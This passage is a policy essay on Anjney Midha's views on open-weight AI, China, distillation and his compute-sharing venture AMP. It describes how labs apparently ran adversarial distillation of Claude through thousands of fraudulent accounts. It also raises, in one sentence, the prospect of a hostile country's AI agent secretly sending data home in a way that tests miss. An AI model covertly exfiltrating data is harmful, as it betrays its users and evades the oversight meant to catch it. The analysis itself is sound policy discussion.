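The argument resumed in Washington in the summer of 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On July 24 a group of companies defended open weights in general in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories on NVIDIA's copy included a16z, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign.

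AMP was not among the first 25 signatories, but it was on the list of more than 270 organizations that Microsoft published on August 3. This is almost certainly Midha's company, since Periodic Labs, where he works part of the week, also signed, but the list gives no details that would confirm it. Midha's name doesn't appear because the list contains only organizations.

The signatories conceded more than Midha had in 2024. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses in open ones. They asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund shared computing and data, but did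 not ask for Midha's zero liability at the model layer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never sought a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model could soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from startups and universities.

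Amodei sells closed models, so he has an interest in this debate, as do the companies that signed the letter. His argument still holds for biology. The letter's claim about defenders fits software best, because a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix to every user, but nobody can update the human immune system that way. Access to the same model could therefore favor defenders in software and attackers in biology, and a general rule for or against open weights would be wrong for one of them.

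### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case whether to release a model's weights. Developers would publish them only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and the conditions would get stricter as models become more capable. For the most sensitive uses, some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Özcan and colleagues also want society to prepare for misuse that these limits don't prevent, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

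Midha would probably object that this again asks developers to prove a negative. Much would depend on who sets the standard and how much evidence is enough, which the proposal leaves to future standards. Restricted access can also fail, and a leaked model is as hard to recall as a published one. In January 2024, Mensch confirmed that an employee of an early Mistral customer had leaked a model that Mistral had shared privately.

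Mistral has since voluntarily adopted a small version of the idea. When it introduced Large 4 on October 6, 2026, it held back the weights for three weeks while security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model with fewer restrictions. Mistral kept training the model during that time, and its Terminal-Bench score rose from 28 to 41 percent, so some testers probably examined a weaker model than the one Mistral published. Mistral had also announced on the first day, before it could know what the testers would find, that it would release the weights by the end of the month.

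## How do China and access to computing power enter his case?

Midha also defends open weights as foreign policy. He thinks other countries will adopt open models whatever American lawmakers do, so the United States should want those models to come from itself or its allies. In 2024 he reportedly called SB 1047 a form of warfare against ourselves. He developed the argument in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as OpenAI's o1.

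### DeepSeek and the 26 days

Midha told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2025 that it took 26 days to get from o1 to DeepSeek's R1. Both are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. He had used the same number in May on an a16z podcast. *主權AI* (Roger's Note, 2025) is an unofficial Chinese translation of that podcast. Both times he contrasted the 26 days with the estimate of experts who had supposedly told Congress a year earlier that China was five or six years behind. He didn't name the experts, so the claim about their testimony is hard to check.

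The 26-day figure is wrong. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and the full model on December 5. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full model. But even 130 days is far less than five years, and R1 and o1 were comparable, with similar scores on hard mathematics problems.

The time between two releases can still understate a country's lead. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger model, a month before R1 came out. In June 2025 Midha gave a more careful estimate, that open models trailed closed ones by about six months or less. This has proved far more accurate than the estimate of five or six years that he attacked. In mid-2026 Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed American observers enough that they asked again how far ahead the United States was. Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial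 Intelligence in National Security* is one example. Late in 2026 Chinese labs still led in open weights and were some months behind the best closed models.

Midha expects China to keep releasing weights because he thinks its government sees them as a source of influence abroad. In his view, DeepSeek does the research and publishes it, while Alibaba earns money by helping businesses use the models. If he is right, American limits on open releases would mostly change whose models the rest of the world uses.

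### Why countries want their own models

Midha admits that nobody has a settled definition of sovereign AI. He says a company's technology chief usually wants to keep AI work out of reach of foreign governments, including the US government, which can demand data from American cloud companies under the CLOUD Act. A prime minister may care more about culture, since citizens will talk every day to models whose values somebody chose. Both also worry about losing access, because a hospital that sends its questions to servers abroad gets no answers if a foreign government turns those servers off.

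Midha calls a country a "hypercenter" if it has enough computing power to compete at the frontier and run its own models. The United States and China qualify, and in May 2025 he thought Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Japan and Europe might join them. Countries with almost no advanced AI data centers are "compute deserts." He suggested that smaller countries learn from Singapore, which had no oil of its own but grew rich by refining other countries' crude and handling their money. He conceded that he didn't know what the AI equivalent would be.

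With open weights, a country can adapt a finished model to its own language and values and run it at home. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that a country could more cheaply collect its literature and records and give them to the leading American developers, who would gladly train on them. He was willing to bet that for the next two to five years those companies would serve even Brazilians better than a Brazilian national champion would. Midha agreed that most countries should leave the first stage of training to a partner, but thought local companies would do better at the last stage because they know the customers.

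Governments that want sovereignty don't always choose open source. Midha himself gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which he says chose to buy a complete package from OpenAI. Open weights appeal most to governments that fear being cut off more than having a slightly worse model.

Owning the model also leaves other dependencies in place. Carnegie Endowment's *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* distinguishes where data centers are, who owns them and who makes their chips, and warns against treating sovereignty as all or nothing. Mistral's planned data center in France would be European-owned but would use chips from the American company NVIDIA. Midha likes this arrangement and compares it to the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War and gained a lasting trading partner. It also suits NVIDIA, whose chief executive promoted national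 AI alongside Midha and Mistral's chief executive in Huang, Mensch and Midha (2025), *Winning the Global AI Race*. But the US government could still block sales of new chips, so the allies would be only partly independent.

### Helping rivals

Rivals can download open models too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use.

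Midha's main answer on China is that it can steal closed weights anyway. In June 2025 he went further and said the United States should export its best technology "to everybody so everybody adopts it, including the Chinese." He thought American limits on chip sales had backfired by pushing China to invest in Huawei, and predicted that within two to three years China could run its models without American chips.

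His export argument works better for chips than for weights. A country that builds its data centers around American chips needs more of them when it expands, which gives the seller some lasting influence. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. That independence is why open weights appeal to allies, but it also means that giving them to China creates little influence there.

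Labenz doubted that China had chips to spare and pointed out that DeepSeek had complained of a shortage. Midha replied that Huawei would catch up and that a country's first data centers decide whose chips it buys for decades. He may be right, but his own business is based on the idea that a shortage of chips holds good researchers back. If so, export controls probably slow Chinese researchers as well, at least until Huawei catches up.

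### The "iron dome"

By 2026 Midha was also worried about how much Chinese labs could learn from American models without ever obtaining their weights. The method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of prompts, saves the answers, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the weaker model to predict each saved answer *y*, one word fragment at a time, from the prompt *x*. In the simplest version, training minimizes the sum

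−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*),

where *p* is the probability that the weaker model gives to the next fragment. The sum shrinks as the weaker model becomes more likely to write what the stronger one wrote. If the answers include worked steps, the weaker model can pick up some of the method along with the result.

Developers routinely use distillation legitimately. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train smaller versions of other open models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image model into smaller open-weight versions. "Adversarial" distillation is unauthorized and carried out at scale on behalf of a foreign rival.

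Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so an account could pass for a busy customer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

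On 20VC in April 2026, Midha called for a coordinated "iron dome," named after Israel's missile defense system, to protect frontier models from such attacks. Accounts of the interview differ on how it would work. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic* describes a shared gateway through which all Western frontier models would answer their users, while Video Highlight's *The Early Days of Anthropic* describes companies sharing information about attacks.

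Sharing information is the easier of the two to defend. If Anthropic bans a reseller, the reseller can move to OpenAI, and neither company sees the whole pattern. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* similarly calls the resale market a coordination failure that no single company can fix. But it argues that detection will change little unless the government punishes offenders. Existing law may not be enough for that. LawAI thinks a trade secret claim would very likely fail, and that treating every breach of a website's terms as theft would go much too far.

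A shared gateway would be a much bigger step, because whoever ran it could see or block requests to every participating model, and an outage could make all of them unavailable. It would also be awkward for the European customers Midha describes, who want local models so that foreigners can't inspect or interrupt their work.

Even a perfect defense against distillation might not stop China from keeping up. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs but that other factors, including their own inventions, hacking and insiders, matter at least as much.

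Midha can support both the iron dome and open weights if he thinks developers should decide what to give away. Black Forest Labs chose to release its smaller models, but Anthropic didn't agree to let MiniMax copy Claude. Midha's remarks in May 2025 also suggest that he sees different roles for closed and open models. He said closed models are usually more capable, while open ones are more efficient because outsiders can improve them, including through distillation.

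The two positions are harder to reconcile as a policy toward China. An iron dome can't protect an open model, because anyone can run a copy outside it. If the United States released its best models openly, as his 2025 remarks about exporting to everyone seem to suggest it should, there would be little left to guard. And if China can already steal the weights whenever it wants, as he also said in 2025, guarding the outputs only prevents distillation, the slower way to copy a model. He could reply that smaller Chinese companies can distill a model but can't steal one, though he doesn't seem to have made that argument.

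He also has a financial interest in protection against distillation, because it would make AMP's investment in Anthropic safer. In Latent Space's 2026 interview *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, he said AMP's fund had put a few hundred million dollars into Anthropic that year.

### Oxygen and AMP

Free weights are of limited use to someone who can't afford to run or retrain them. Midha said in May 2025 that the location of a model's weights mattered less than the location of the machines running it. His work on access to chips is the practical side of his claim that open AI is fairer.

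At a16z he designed Oxygen, a program that gave the firm's startups access to chips. The program had more than 20,000 chips, according to *The Compute Kingmaker* (2025). If they were all H100s and were used together to train one model, they could have reached SB 1047's threshold in about five months.

Andreessen Horowitz also began giving grants to open-source AI developers in August 2023, without taking a stake in their work. Two of Midha's colleagues, Matt Bornstein and Rajko Radovanović, announced the program, and Midha's own role in it is unclear.

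AMP extends Oxygen's design to companies outside a single firm's portfolio. It pools computing capacity from cloud companies and shares it among research teams. Each member gets a guaranteed base amount and can ask for more when needed. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* explains that AMP mostly doesn't own data centers or chips itself.

Suppose two labs each normally use 1,000 chips but need 3,000 during a big experiment. They would have to rent 6,000 in total if each rented its own. If they share chips and run their experiments at different times, 4,000 are enough. If both want to experiment in the same week, they lose the saving unless one waits, and somebody has to decide which one.

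AMP's size depends on whether one counts planned or contracted capacity. AMP reported in May 2026 that it would have 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of the year and was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts within five years. At roughly two kilowatts per modern chip, including cooling, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips. Midha told Latent Space that he wanted a steady 1.2 gigawatts, which he valued at about $40 billion of cloud spending, and that AMP had not secured all of it. The $1.3 billion that investors had committed by May would cover about 3 percent of that amount, so customers or lenders would have to provide most of the rest.

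### Who gets the chips?

*The Compute Kingmaker* objected to Oxygen because whoever hands out scarce chips can decide which startups survive. It called Midha the gatekeeper of one of Silicon Valley's largest private collections of chips.

Midha says AMP is a neutral coordinator, like the independent operators that run regional electricity grids. But under principles the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set out in 1996, such operators and their employees should have no financial interest in the companies trading on the grid. AMP doesn't meet that standard, because its investment arm starts AI labs and buys shares in them. The six founding members on its fact sheet are Periodic Labs, Black Forest Labs, ElevenLabs, Mistral, Arena and Sesame. In April 2026 Midha sat on the boards of five of them, and he was an early personal investor in ElevenLabs.

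AMP may still treat outsiders fairly. New companies often start with customers who trust their founder, and members can rent chips elsewhere. But shortages make the conflict of interest more serious. Midha told Latent Space that the spare capacity he had expected by the end of 2026 was already gone, and that founders who had raised billions were texting him to ask for chips. He hopes to turn AMP into an open system that anyone can join as a buyer or seller. Published rules for who gets chips in a shortage would help him show that AMP is neutral.

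AMP also supports some people who can't pay. Midha said it had set aside a couple of thousand H100s for nonprofit research, including university labs. That is generous by academic standards but a small share of the planned grid. AMP doesn't seem to require its members to publish their weights, so it spreads access to chips more directly than it spreads open models.

### Washington and Chinese models

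In 2026 American officials went from worrying about how Chinese labs trained their models to considering whether American companies should use them. War on the Rocks reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had issued a memo on adversarial distillation. By May, concern about distillation was driving bills in Congress, an executive order and committee inquiries aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models, according to Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026). Lambert warned that politicians were confusing distillation, an ordinary training method, with the fraud some companies had used to carry it out. The reported proposal to ban American companies from using Chinese open models prompted the industry's open letter in July.

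A ban could stop American companies from offering these models or building products on them, but it couldn't recall copies or bind users in other countries. American startups would lose some of the best free models, while foreign competitors kept them. Midha feared a similar result from SB 1047. A ban would also remove competitors to Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which gives him a financial reason to favor it.

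He doesn't seem to have taken a public position on a ban, and his earlier remarks could support either side. In 2025 he wanted America to beat Chinese models by exporting better ones. But he also warned that an AI agent trained by a hostile country might secretly send data back to that country, and that tests before release might not catch it. This risk is a reason to keep such models out of sensitive systems, even if ordinary businesses may use them. He also complained that China had blocked American internet companies and the United States had never responded in kind.

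His 2026 remarks on alignment are mostly about people. Researchers usually use the word for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Midha told Latent Space that he would like to found a "Department of Alignment" at Stanford, using the word to mean keeping investors, engineers and the public working toward the same end as an organization grows. On 20VC he reportedly called this harder than aligning AI.

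He did praise Anthropic's caution. He told Latent Space that AI systems are statistical and sometimes make mistakes, and that there will be risk until researchers can understand their inner workings. He also said the company had worried that a mistake by Claude in a critical setting would bring massive liability, and described its constant attention to safety as a way to prevent that. This is consistent with his 2024 call for zero liability only if he would hold developers responsible for their models' own mistakes but not for what criminals do with them. He made no such exception at the time.
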